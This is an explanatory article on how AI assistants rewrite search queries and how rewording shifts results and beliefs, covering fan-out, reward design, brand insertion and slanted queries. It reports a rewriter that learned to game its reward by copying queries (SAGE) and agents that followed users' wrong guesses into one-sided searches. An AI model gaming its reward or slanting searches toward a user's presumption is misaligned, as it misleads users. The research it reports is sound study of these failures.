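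That defence is much weaker when the model mistakes the subject. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Where was Cesare Mori born?", a question about an Italian official who fought the Sicilian Mafia in the 1920s. The model wrote a passage about the death of Cesare Borgia, the Renaissance nobleman. HyDE replaced the question with this passage, so the search no longer mentioned Mori and would look for real pages that resemble a text about Borgia. Query2doc kept the question in front of the passage, which left some chance of finding pages about Mori.

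Goyal and colleagues used fairly small models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters. Larger models probably make such mistakes less often, and Wang and colleagues found more factual errors in passages from smaller models. But developers have a reason to use a small model for this step when their product has to answer within seconds. In 2023, Query2doc's call to a large model took more than two seconds, compared with 16 milliseconds for an ordinary keyword search.

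Gao and colleagues assume that each query has one meaning and leave ambiguous queries to future work. If half the passages invented for "football" are about soccer and half are about American football, their average falls between the two and may not be close to either.

The passage a tool invents to search with can also take a side on the user's question. Tay (2026), in *When AI Search Makes Up the Query Input*, imagines asking an academic search tool whether Google Scholar can be used alone for systematic reviews, which try to find all the research on a question. Before looking anything up, the tool writes a passage stating that Google Scholar is not sufficient, then searches with that passage. Most vendors of such tools do not show users this step. Tay argues that searching with an invented passage isn't necessarily a problem, because even a false one can help find relevant pages.

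He is probably right about simple facts, since a passage with the wrong birthplace for Mori still resembles a page with the right one. But on a disputed question, a passage arguing that caffeine is harmful may be closer to pages that agree with it than to pages that don't. How much closer depends on whether the encoder picks up a text's position as well as its topic. Wang and Gao's tests measured whether the results were relevant, and a list of ten pages about the dangers of caffeine could count as relevant.

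### Splitting the request and searching again

Fan-out, which sends several queries for one request, makes the most sense when no single page is likely to answer the whole question. Google's *Introducing AI Mode in Australia* gives the example of a request for a table comparing the taste, ease of use and equipment of different coffee brewing methods. AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine, breaks such a request into subtopics and sends many queries "on your behalf". According to Google's *AI features and your website*, its models also find more supporting pages while the answer is being written.

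Todorovic said the queries run at the same time on Google's ordinary retrieval and ranking systems. Google has not disclosed how many it typically sends, and Search Engine Journal describes outside estimates of 8 to 12 as unconfirmed. Search Engine Land reports that ChatGPT, Perplexity, Microsoft Copilot and Grok use similar methods.

An assistant may also search again after reading the first results. In OpenAI's drug example, ChatGPT might follow its first query with "CHS-114 conference 2025". The researcher never mentioned CHS-114, so the name presumably came from the first results. Drugs that didn't appear in those results would be less likely to get their own follow-up query. Similarly, an assistant that began with "caffeine health risks" might find pages about anxiety and search next for "caffeine anxiety".

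*From Token to Action* (2025) tested whether repeated rewriting moves a query away from the original question. Its system rewrote each query up to 16 times, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated how well each version preserved the person's intent, from 0 to 1. The average score stayed above 0.9 at every step. This is good evidence that the searches stayed on topic, although an average can hide a few failures. It is less clear whether GPT-4o-mini would have given a lower score to a query like "caffeine health risks" for presuming an answer.

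Deep research tools, which search many times and write long reports, depend heavily on this loop. OpenAI doesn't explain on its search page how its deep research feature rewrites requests. In one published design, *QREF* (2026), a separate model sits between the research assistant and the search engine. At every step, this model rewrites the queries the assistant is about to send, using the original question and the assistant's reasoning so far. Two models may therefore have processed the person's words before any search takes place.

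### Combining the results

Several queries produce several ranked lists, which the assistant has to merge. A widely used method is reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each page a score based on its position in every list where it appears:

Score = sum of 1 / (k + rank)

The constant k, usually 60, reduces the advantage of ranking first. Suppose an assistant searches for "is caffeine bad for me?" and for three rewrites: "caffeine health risks", "caffeine side effects" and "caffeine anxiety". A balanced page ranks first for the person's own words but does not appear in the other lists, so it scores 1/61, or about 0.016. A page about the dangers of caffeine ranks third for each rewrite but does not appear in the first list, so it scores 3/63, or about 0.048. The second page would still score higher than the balanced page if it ranked 122nd for each rewrite.

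The usual reason for rewarding pages like this is that a page found through several wordings is more likely to be relevant. That works well if the queries have different flaws. But the three rewrites above are all based on the assumption that caffeine is harmful, so combining their results effectively counts that assumption three times. A good balanced page would probably appear in some of the other lists too, which would narrow the gap. An assistant could also give extra weight to the list for the person's own words, if it searches for them.

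OpenAI and Google do not publish how their assistants combine results. Todorovic said only that AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's results, combine "an interesting selection" of what the queries return. The method can be just as unclear in academic search tools. Tay notes that Web of Science's Smart Search merges keyword and vector results and then "somehow ranks" them.

### What rewriters are trained to do

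An assistant can instruct a general language model to rewrite a request, or it can use a model trained for the job. Much of the recent research on training these models uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Large Language Models for Information Retrieval* (2023) explains that there is no obvious way to score a rewrite directly. Researchers therefore usually score it by the results it leads to, such as whether the right page ranks highly or the final answer is correct.

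Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepRetrieval*, used a typical reward:

Reward = retrieval score + format score

The retrieval score measures how well the rewritten query finds pages already marked as relevant, and the format score measures whether the output has the right structure. On a task based on PubMed, a database of medical research, the original queries found 10.4% of the relevant publications within the first 3,000 results. After training, a small model's rewrites found 65.1%. Someone reviewing the evidence on a treatment could miss most of the relevant research by using the original queries.

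The reward protects the person's meaning only indirectly. Pages are marked as relevant to the original request, so a rewrite that changes the subject will usually score badly. A rewrite that adds a slant can score well more easily. If the pages marked as relevant to a caffeine question happen to be about its risks, adding "risks" to the query will raise the score. Training also penalizes the model for moving too far from its earlier version, but not for departing from the words the person typed.

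Other systems use variations on the same idea. *ConvSearch-R1* (2025) rewrites messages in conversations and gives larger rewards when the right passage ranks in the top ten. *Annotation-Free Reinforcement Learning Query Rewriting via Verifiable Search Reward* (2025) trains a separate rewriter for each search system, because different systems respond to different wordings. *HindSearch* (2026) describes the standard method for assistants that search several times as rewarding only a final answer that exactly matches the correct one. QREF rewards queries that find information the assistant's own queries missed.

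*SAGE* (2025) goes further and penalises the model for returning the person's words unchanged. It reports that modern search systems often did well with the original query, so the rewriter learned to earn high scores by copying it. *SAGE* treats this as a loophole because the aim was for the model to discover better wordings. But a high score for a copied request may mean that the request didn't need rewriting.

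A few published rewards measure how well queries preserve what the person meant. *ChatR1* (2025) adds an "intent reward" to its reward for a good answer. The intent reward compares the words in each query with a human's rewrite and counts only the best match, so one close query is enough to score well, even if the others depart from what the person meant.

Shared words are also a poor guide to meaning. Suppose the human's version is "is caffeine safe during pregnancy". The slanted query "caffeine dangers during pregnancy" shares three words with it and scores 0.67 out of 1 on F1, the standard overlap score. The neutral query "caffeine pregnancy safety" shares two and scores 0.5.

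In *WeFair*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) use a stricter reward for video search on WeChat, Tencent's Chinese messaging app. They looked for people who searched, clicked on nothing, reworded their search and then watched a result for more than ten seconds. They then used language models to check that the new wording had the same purpose and that the person's earlier activity supported it. In the last stage of training, a rewrite earns a reward only if it exactly matches the person's own rewording. The model also earns a reward for leaving a request alone when it should.

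Ren and colleagues wanted to prevent what they call intent drift, where a rewritten query no longer matches what the person wanted. For example, someone searching for "crepe cake" wants videos of people eating it, but the rewrite leads to recipes. The researchers warn that training on what people go on to watch can make this worse, because it favours engaging videos over what the person was looking for. Their own training includes a stage based on what people watched, but a stricter reward comes after it.

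Their main model drifted in 5.4% of cases, compared with 13.3% to 16.5% for other rewriters trained for the task. One of those rewriters, WeWrite, was also trained on people's own rewordings, but its reward gave partial credit for similar words. General-purpose models without this training drifted in 4.2% to 6.1% of cases, so training a rewriter can apparently make drift worse. Some trained rewriters also changed almost every request. One left alone only 4.5% of the requests that needed no change.

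In a ten-day test on WeChat, people had to reword their searches 2.4% less often with the new model, and clicks rose by 3.0%. Tencent now uses it in a system that handles more than 100 million searches a day, so rewarding fidelity is practical on a large scale. But finding the right cake video is a much easier test of fidelity than keeping a health question neutral. Neither WeFair's reward nor ChatR1's checks whether a rewrite presumes an answer.

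### How much rewriting helps

Rewriting a query can improve search results, but the gains depend heavily on the search system. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten rewriting methods under the same conditions on nine sets of searches, covering subjects such as science, finance and news. The table gives average ranking scores out of 100 for rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. SPLADE is a form of keyword search that already adds related words.

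| Search system | Original query | Query2doc with examples | Best of the ten methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 42.1 | 52.1 | 52.6 |
| Keyword search with built-in expansion (SPLADE) | 53.9 | 51.8 | 52.1 |
| Vector search (BGE) | 52.8 | 59.4 | 59.9 |

Plain keyword search improved by about ten points, but all ten rewriting methods lowered SPLADE's average. Bigdeli and colleagues suggest that SPLADE's built-in expansion leaves little for a rewriter to add. Earlier studies mostly tested rewriting with plain keyword search, so they probably make it look more helpful for newer systems than it is.

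The gain for vector search is probably smaller than it appears in the table. On one set of especially hard searches, the original queries scored only 17.8 and found 23% of the relevant pages, while queries rewritten by any of the ten methods found at least 83%. The original queries did not do this badly in the other two search systems, so the low baseline may be a mistake. Without that set, the best method's gain shrinks from about 7 points to 2.5.

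ArguAna is a dataset that tests whether a search system can find the counterargument to a given argument. All ten rewriting methods improved plain keyword search on it but made vector search slightly worse. Rewriting can therefore help or hinder a search for opposing views, depending on the search system.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much a simple rewrite changes a query. Their queries grew from an average of 7.3 words to 8.3, kept 57% of the original terms and gained 3.8 new ones. Most changes were grammatical. For example, "When was *The Private Life of Helen of Troy* published?" became a question about its publication date. Names, usually the most important part of a factual question, survived intact in only 72.5% of cases.

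They also tested whether rewriting queries reduces the biases of vector search systems. The biases they studied were preferences for pages that are short, repeat names, use the same words as the query or put the answer near the start. These preferences aren't political, but they can still affect what people learn. For example, a short page about caffeine may have less room for qualifications. The researchers compared pairs of pages that contained the same facts but differed in one of these features. Simple rewriting reduced their overall measure of bias by 54%, more than HyDE or Query2doc did.

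However, that measure depends on how consistently a system prefers one kind of page, so it can also fall because the scores have become more erratic. Goyal and colleagues concluded that this explained much of the drop. In a harder test, one page had all the favoured features but no answer, while the other had the answer surrounded by unrelated text. With simple rewriting, the three search systems they reported chose the page with the answer at most 3.6% of the time. HyDE raised this to 20% for one system, and to 26% when the model had first been trained on the document the test pages came from.

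## What the rewritten query adds, drops or changes

The questions that Goyal and colleagues rewrote averaged about seven words, so there was little to cut. People write much longer messages to commercial assistants. Amani and colleagues analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, together with the searches each assistant ran. Nearly 80% of the users' messages had more than 20 words, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15. Assistants often sent several queries per message, and the median ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok, so a word missing from one query may appear in another.

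Dropping a word from the query does not always matter. In *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a study by a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, someone asked ChatGPT to "suggest an accounting software (limit to 1)". One of ChatGPT's queries was "best accounting software for small business". The query left out the limit, but the model could still follow it when writing the answer. The added words "small business" matter more because they affect which pages come back. Someone else asked about document management for law firms, and both of the queries Tannenbaum lists were for open-source software. He prints only excerpts of the messages, so either person may have mentioned these details elsewhere.

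### When the user guesses wrong

A person who asks a question often has an answer in mind. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested how agents search when that answer is wrong. Agents here are language models that choose their own searches and which results to open.

To stop the models from answering from what they learned in training, the researchers invented everything the questions were about. A program created 200 small fictional worlds, each with a question and about two dozen very short documents. In one world, the question is who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". Three documents are firsthand records that name the right author, Dagny Vantiel. Three later ones wrongly credit Maren Corvane, and the rest are irrelevant. An agent could take up to eight actions in total. It could search by keyword, see up to three titles and snippets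 at a time, and open documents in full.

Each agent faced the same worlds twice. In one run, it got only the question. In the other, the user also said they believed the answer was Corvane but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. Xiao and Yu recorded whether the search results included any document supporting the right answer, whether the agent opened one, and whether its final answer was correct.

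Some of the models were also tested with one of two added instructions. One was to search for evidence against the agent's leading hypothesis before answering, and the other was to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table gives all changes in percentage points. The last two columns show how much each instruction changed accuracy when the user had guessed wrong.

| Model | Effect of wrong guess on finding contrary evidence | Effect of wrong guess on accuracy | Accuracy change from "search for evidence against" | Accuracy change from "read both sides" |
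|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −55.5 | −43.5 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −41.0 | −42.0 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | −9.5 | −34.0 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.5 | −21.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| GLM-5 | 0.0 | −21.2 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | −15.2 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +1.0 | +2.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
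| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +2.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

The two OpenAI models mostly went wrong at the search itself. Luna found contrary evidence in 76% of worlds without the guess and in only 20.5% with it. The three Claude models at the bottom of the table were unaffected, since their small gains could easily be chance. Qwen3-Next still found most of the contrary documents but opened them much less often. GLM-5, MiniMax and Haiku found about as much contrary evidence as before, and usually opened it, but gave more wrong answers anyway. (Xiao and Yu also tested Claude Fable 5, but left it out of this comparison because too many of its responses were missing.)

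The queries help explain what happened to Luna. The share containing Corvane's name rose from 14% without a guess from the user to 79% with one. The search tool matches words, so any query containing "Corvane" favours documents about Corvane. But an agent that wanted to test the guess fairly, as the user had asked, might type the name too. Xiao and Yu therefore can't tell whether Luna was only copying the user's words or was looking for evidence that the user was right.

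Both problems give the user the same one-sided results, but they need different fixes. If the problem is copying, a second query without the name might be enough. A search engine that matches meaning as well as words might also find Vantiel's documents from a query about Corvane, so the losses could be smaller on the real web.

When the user's guess was right, accuracy was 2.0 to 30.5 points higher than with no guess, and Luna gained most. Discarding users' guesses altogether would therefore be a mistake.

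Telling the agents to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis recovered most of Luna's lost accuracy and nearly all of Sol's. Telling them to "read both sides" helped less, perhaps because an agent that has seen only Corvane's name has no second candidate to read about. The first instruction raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30.1 points even though the agent found contrary evidence no more often, so the instruction must have changed how the model used the evidence it found. MiniMax opened contrary documents more often under the first instruction but became less accurate. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory, and the results don't support giving every assistant the same instruction.

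Even the models that resisted a wrong guess were sensitive to the order of the results. In a separate experiment with no guess, Xiao and Yu swapped two documents on the first page of results. Putting the document with the wrong answer above the one with the right answer made Sonnet 5 choose the wrong answer 15 points more often, and Opus 5 26 points more often. When the models instead received all the evidence in full at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. The agents could take only three actions in this experiment, which probably made the first result more important than it would be in a long search. Still, a rewritten query could mislead a model just by moving the opposing pages down the list.

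A presumption can also affect how a model reads the pages it finds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) isolates this stage using three versions of each real health question: one neutral, one that presumed the medically correct answer and one that presumed the wrong answer. The study paired these with preselected documents, so the wording could not affect what the model retrieved.

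Their main finding was that misleading documents that a language model had generated to look credible made answers agree much less with the medical evidence. The effect was much smaller when models also had helpful documents. An assistant can lose that protection if its search query presumes that a remedy works, because the search may not return pages that contradict this. The model then has only its training to set against a misleading page.

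### Products the user never named

Assistants also add possible answers to the query. For *ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches*, the search consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan read ChatGPT's queries in the data it sends to the browser. When he asked for the best AI note-taking app without naming any products, ChatGPT's first query named seven: Granola, Notion AI, Otter, Fireflies, Fathom, Mem and Limitless. ChatGPT then searched several of those companies' websites one at a time.

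In 21 of 27 conversations, ChatGPT's first search query named brands that Mohanadasan had not typed. He looked only at first queries because ChatGPT could have taken the names in later ones from search results. In a later test, he asked for recommendations without using the word "best", and ChatGPT supplied names in ten of eleven cases. When he asked for alternatives to Zendesk, which makes customer service software, it searched for a rival called Help Scout. When he named the brands himself, as in "Xero or QuickBooks for a small business", it used those names.

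The lists changed when he repeated his requests. Five of the six language-learning apps appeared again, but a list of six accounting products shrank to just QuickBooks, and a query that had named four web hosts became a search for independent reviews.

These findings come from one paid ChatGPT account in Dubai, mostly over two days in July 2026, and Mohanadasan asked mainly about software. He also sells services to companies that want to appear in AI answers. He warns that his percentages show only a direction and that ChatGPT was personalising some searches. For example, a request about meal kits produced a query mentioning Dubai. Some of the brands could also have come from saved memories or earlier chats.

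Chen and Koudas (2026) provide the best check on that possibility in *What Drives AI Citations?*. They replayed hundreds of questions about American home internet providers through AI companies' developer interfaces, which don't include a user's saved memories or past chats. They found that ChatGPT adds brands it already has information about to its searches, so personalisation can't be the whole explanation. In a second market, made up of small business-software companies, the models had little information about the brands, and a company could hold a steady place in the answers only if the search found evidence about it.

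Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, measured how this varies with a brand's popularity, using the number of Google searches for its name. They put shopping questions from the Italian market to three assistants. For one of these, GPT-5.5, they could see the order of its searches. Of the travel brands in its answers, 45% of those in the most popular fifth were already in its first search, compared with 7% of those in the least popular fifth. In insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%. The researchers report a clear difference in only these two of their four sectors.

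These percentages can't be compared directly with the 21 out of 27 conversations, because they count brands rather than conversations. If a first query names two brands and the answer recommends ten, Mohanadasan would count one conversation with added brands, while Monaco and colleagues would count two brands out of ten. The academic studies therefore confirm that ChatGPT adds names, and the Italian one also shows that many recommended brands come up only later in the process.

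Assistants rewrite queries in different ways. Peec AI, which sells tracking of AI answers, analysed 5 million queries from April 2026. It found that ChatGPT added brand names and words such as "best" and "reviews", while Perplexity mostly kept the same search and removed filler words. Grok sent 6.8 queries per message, compared with ChatGPT's 2.1, and often moved from a broad search to comparisons between brands.

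Putting known products into a query helps the assistant find their current prices and features instead of whatever page ranks well for "best note-taking app". But the assistant considers a newer or smaller product only if a broader query finds it.

In Mohanadasan's study, brands named in ChatGPT's queries appeared in the answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands that appeared only in the search results. However, a model with enough information about a brand to search for it would probably recommend it anyway. Tannenbaum studied a much larger collection of answers from OpenAI's models. A company's brand appeared in 64.4% of answers when a query named it but the company's own site wasn't among the listed sources, and in 2.8% when no query named it and its site wasn't listed. The first figure is based on only 59 answers, and this study can't show that the query caused the difference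 either.

Monaco and colleagues also asked the same questions with web search switched off. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another got 0.87 more mentions per 100 answers without web search and 0.89 more with it. On average, then, searching barely changed the advantage of popular brands, so the brand names in the queries probably reflect a preference that the model already has.

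But searching can make that preference look better supported. In 95.5% of the cases where GPT-5.5 mentioned a brand after a search, at least one retrieved page contained the brand's name. Someone who follows the links may find the brand on an apparently independent page without knowing that the assistant had searched for that brand.

The same study includes an example of rewriting that served the user well. Some requests came with a short description of the buyer, including a wish to spend as little as possible. With this description, the assistants included a price word in at least one query in 86 to 96% of cases in three sectors, compared with 25 to 46% without it. Popular brands also had a somewhat smaller advantage, since queries that kept the buyer's budget left less room for the default list of famous names.

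It is harder to say how often assistants add candidates to questions that aren't about shopping. In Tannenbaum's sample of 80 real requests to ChatGPT, 18 of the 23 commercial ones led to a search, but only 2 of the 55 informational ones did. Assistants also differ greatly in how often they search. When Amani and colleagues gave four models the same 1,000 messages through their developer interfaces, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat ran searches for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. Whether a question about history or health becomes a query at all may therefore depend on the service.

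### Where and when the assistant looks

A query can also limit a search to certain sites and dates. In a follow-up article, *ChatGPT Rebuilt Its Search Tool. I Read the New Language It Speaks*, Mohanadasan describes a new format he captured on 20 August 2026 while asking eight questions from the same account. Each web search now had fields for the query, a number and sometimes a website. For example, a search for Zendesk's prices had the number 30 and the address zendesk.com.

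He thinks the number is the maximum age of a page in days. OpenAI has not confirmed this as far as he knows, but the pattern fits. The number was 2 in a search for a share price, 7 for football results, 30 for product prices and 90 for a company's earnings guidance. If he is right, a price list that is still accurate but hasn't changed for two months might not appear in the results.

Restricting a search to one company's website makes sense for prices, because the company is the best authority on what it charges, but the site is a poor place to learn about the product's faults. ChatGPT seems to have looked elsewhere for those. In the conversation about customer service software, it also searched the discussion site Reddit, with the number 365 and a query that named six products. It was looking for opinions on products it had already listed, rather than asking which products people liked.

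In that conversation, ChatGPT retrieved 221 items, including 84 Reddit threads, but cited none of the threads in its answer. Mohanadasan suspects that the threads influenced its verdicts anyway. He acknowledges that the model may equally not have used them, and that the data can't show which is true.

A restriction can also be wrong. When he asked about tools that track brands in AI answers, ChatGPT restricted its search for one of them, Profound, to profound.ai. The company's address is tryprofound.com, so the search found nothing. A broader query found the right site, so the company still appeared in the answer, but the mistake used up one of the model's four searches.

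Other observers also see a shift towards restricted searches, but their timing differs from Mohanadasan's. The programmer Simon Willison reports figures from Promptwatch, another company that tracks AI answers. For weeks, only 0.3 to 0.5% of ChatGPT's queries used the "site:" command, which limits a search to one website. Promptwatch then recorded a notable change in August, around the release of GPT-5.6. Mohanadasan's July captures already contain many such queries, so his account or his choice of questions was probably unusual. Grok was using the command regularly before then, and Peec AI found it in 18.3% of Grok's chats in April.

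Ray (2026), in *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries*, suggests that ChatGPT is limiting its searches to sites it already treats as reliable to avoid spam. That would be useful, since many companies now write pages specifically to influence assistants, but it also gives the assistant more control over what counts as a source. Someone who asks whether caffeine is bad for them would get different material from a search limited to government health sites than from one limited to Reddit, even if the query were worded identically.

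### Rewrites that serve a different goal

Some rewrites keep the topic but change what the person is trying to do. When Mohanadasan typed "our meeting notes are a mess and nobody writes them up", ChatGPT searched for the official price of Granola, a note-taking app. An app might help, but so might appointing someone to take notes. A similar complaint about spending too much on customer support software led to no search, so ChatGPT does not turn every complaint into a product search.

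The clearest measurement of a mismatch between a rewriter's goal and a user's comes from an image-generation experiment. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024), participants tried to reproduce a target picture by describing it to an image generator. Each person saw one of 15 pictures and had at least ten attempts, and the most successful fifth received a bonus. The analysis covers 1,893 participants and more than 18,000 prompts from December 2023.

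Each participant used one of three randomly assigned systems: the older DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 without prompt rewriting, or DALL-E 3 with its usual rewriting, in which GPT-4 revised each prompt first. Participants did not know their prompts might be revised. For the DALL-E 3 group without rewriting, GPT-4 received a hidden instruction to leave prompts unchanged, which it mostly followed.

A computer model scored how closely each image resembled the target. The plain DALL-E 3 group beat the DALL-E 2 group by an average of 0.0164 points on this scale. With rewriting, the lead was only 0.0069. The share of the newer model's benefit that disappeared was therefore

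1 − 0.0069 / 0.0164 ≈ 0.58

or 58%, with a 95% confidence interval of 40 to 76%. When Jahani and colleagues read the revised prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly altered what the person meant.

Rewriting removed a bit more than half of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2, but that advantage was small to begin with, only about a fifth of the typical spread in scores. The task also put rewriting at a disadvantage, because extra detail gets in the way when someone is trying to copy a particular picture. The same detail might please someone who types "a cat" and hopes for an attractive image.

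Rewriting may have done part of its damage by interfering with learning. People using plain DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer than those of the DALL-E 2 group, and they tended to build on their previous attempts. Jahani and colleagues attribute about half of the newer model's benefit to this adaptation. When another model changes the words, people have a harder time learning from an attempt because they can't tell which changes in the result came from their own edits. People have much the same problem when they reword a question for an assistant that rewrites it before searching.

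Google's Gemini is the best-known case of an image generator apparently adding a social aim to people's requests. In February 2024, users found that it drew people of varied ethnicities even when this was plainly historically wrong, as with German soldiers of the Second World War. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people while it worked on the problem. The company said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where that was clearly wrong.

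Many commentators concluded that Gemini had been silently adding words such as "diverse" to prompts. That is plausible, because image services do rewrite prompts, but Google explained its aim but not the exact mechanism. Training could have produced some of the same results without any added words.

A request for a picture of a doctor leaves the doctor's sex and ethnicity open, so the generator has to choose. Without correction, it may draw the same kind of person nearly every time because its training pictures mostly showed that kind of person. Adding variety is a reasonable way to fill that gap. A request for a German soldier in 1943 leaves much less open. Applying the same rule to both requests is enough to explain why Google's generator wrongly added variety to the soldiers too, though critics accused the company of pushing a political agenda.

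### Rewriting for profit

In October 2023 the magazine Wired published an opinion article that accused Google of secretly replacing people's queries with ones that earned the company more money. According to the extract quoted by OSnews, a technology news site, this probably happened billions of times a day. Someone who searched for "children's clothing", for example, would unknowingly get a search for "NIKOLAI-brand kidswear". The article's author had worked for DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine.

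The author had seen a slide during the US government's antitrust trial against Google. Google replied that the slide was about matching advertisements to searches. It denied replacing queries with more profitable ones and said its advertising systems do not affect unpaid results.

A search engine uses a query to find pages and, separately, to choose ads. An advertiser may pay to appear when people search for "kids' clothing", and Google may also show that ad to someone who types "children's clothing". This looser matching makes more advertisers compete for the same space, which can raise Google's income. It changes the ads a person sees without requiring any change to the query that finds the unpaid results. A slide about ad matching would therefore not support the article's central claim.

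Wired removed the article within days. Its editors wrote that they had reviewed the piece and material they received after publication, and had decided that it did not meet their standards. They did not say which statements were wrong. The retraction leaves the accusation without its main support, though it doesn't prove that no search engine has ever changed a query for money.

Assistants now raise the same question more directly. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT and promised that the ads would not influence its answers. The promise concerns answers, not queries, but OpenAI would still break it if an advertiser paid to have its name added to a query and the results changed what ChatGPT recommended.

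Some of ChatGPT's queries already have a purely commercial purpose. Semrush, which sells search marketing tools, found in an experiment that when ChatGPT shows a row of products, it runs one set of queries for the written answer and another on Google Shopping, whose results usually determine which products appear. Mohanadasan's August captures also include a separate product lookup for robot vacuums and mattresses, but not for software. The text and products a person sees may therefore come from different searches.

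These findings show that assistants search differently when there is something to buy, but they don't show that anyone has paid for a place in a query. As of late 2026, the published captures and academic studies suggest a simpler explanation for the brand names: models tend to search for brands they learned about in training. Chen and Koudas found the names in queries sent through a developer interface, and Monaco and colleagues found that popular brands had the same advantage with web search switched off.

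A single suspicious query would not show that advertising had changed which brands the model adds to a query. Mohanadasan's accounting request produced six brand names on one run and only QuickBooks on the next. If QuickBooks had bought an advertisement in between, the second query would have looked like proof of a paid placement. To detect a real one, researchers would need to repeat the same requests many times, before and after a company starts advertising, and check that the model had not changed.

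## How a changed query changes beliefs

A rewritten query can bring back different pages without changing what anyone believes. Testing whether it changes beliefs requires varying the query and keeping everything else the same. Leung and Urminsky did this in 21 studies with 9,906 people, mostly using search engines. In some studies, people typed a query and unknowingly received the results for another one, which is close to what happens when an assistant rewrites a request without telling the user.

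### Beliefs affect what people type

To see how often people slant their own queries, Leung and Urminsky asked 768 people for their opinions on six topics, including caffeine and nuclear energy, and then asked what they would type into Google to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each query leaned. Depending on the topic, 9 to 34% of the queries took a side, and queries tended to lean toward the opinions people already held.

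Belief and wording were only weakly correlated (0.13 to 0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation), sharing at most 6% of their variation. The correlation was 0.34 among another 713 people, who each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of this group said they had worded their query to confirm what they believed, and excluding them lowered the correlation only slightly, to 0.31. Some people may not notice or admit to such a motive, but most were probably just typing the worry or hope they had in mind.

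Real searches follow a similar pattern. Between the American election of November 2020 and Joe Biden's inauguration, people in more Republican states were more likely to search for "Trump win" or "Trump won" rather than "Biden win" or "Biden won". The correlation with a state's Republican vote share was 0.53. But state averages usually correlate more strongly than individuals' answers, so this figure doesn't mean that politics shapes queries more than views on food do.

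Other researchers disagree about how much this matters for political searches. *Generic or Specific Search Terms* (Zumofen, 2023) found that citizens looking up a policy issue rarely search only for like-minded sources. *Google, how should I vote?* (Vziatysheva, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of Swiss citizens before votes on retirement policy and found no direct evidence that people chose queries to suit their views. *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections* (Trielli and Diakopoulos, 2020) found that Americans with different ideologies could use different words to look up candidates, but the differences were too small to change the results they got from Google.

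Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic amplification of biases on Google Search*, found the opposite for abortion. People with opposing attitudes used different vocabulary and received different results, and their search histories added to the difference. The findings may conflict because the topics differ. A search for a candidate's name probably returns much the same pages whatever other words the user types, while each side of the abortion debate has its own vocabulary.

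Most of the queries that Leung and Urminsky collected took no side. A system that rewrote them as directional queries would add a slant that the users had not expressed.

### What a directional query does

Leung and Urminsky measured the effect of the query itself by randomly assigning 1,658 people to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Each person ran the search on Google, uploaded a screenshot of the results and then gave their opinion. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average before the search, so the search probably caused any difference in their opinions.

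People's beliefs followed the assigned query on all six topics. The table also includes results from a later study in which 774 people read an answer from ChatGPT instead of searching.

| Topic | People's own queries that took a side | Correlation with prior belief | Effect of opposite queries on Google (d) | Effect of opposite queries to ChatGPT (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health effects of caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | Printed as 0.1, but doubtful |
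| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Impact of nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Economic impact of coronavirus | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | Not tested |
| Impact of bitcoin on society | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | Not tested |

These effect sizes compare two opposite slants, so they overstate what happens when a neutral query becomes a slanted one. In the caffeine study, a third group searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks" and rated caffeine 4.43 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 where higher means healthier. People who searched only for benefits rated it 5.06, and people who searched only for risks rated it 3.51. Compared with the balanced query, the effect sizes were 0.45 for the benefits query and 0.60 for the risks query, roughly half the 1.08 in the table.

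An assigned phrase might influence people regardless of what the search finds. Someone told to look up "caffeine health risks" may conclude that caffeine is risky, or guess what the researchers hope to hear. To test this, Leung and Urminsky showed 251 people the same page of results, from the balanced query, but presented it as the results for one of the three caffeine queries. The groups' beliefs did not differ noticeably (p = 0.52), so the search results must account for most of the effect. With about 84 people per group, the test could have missed a small effect of the wording, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as 1.08.

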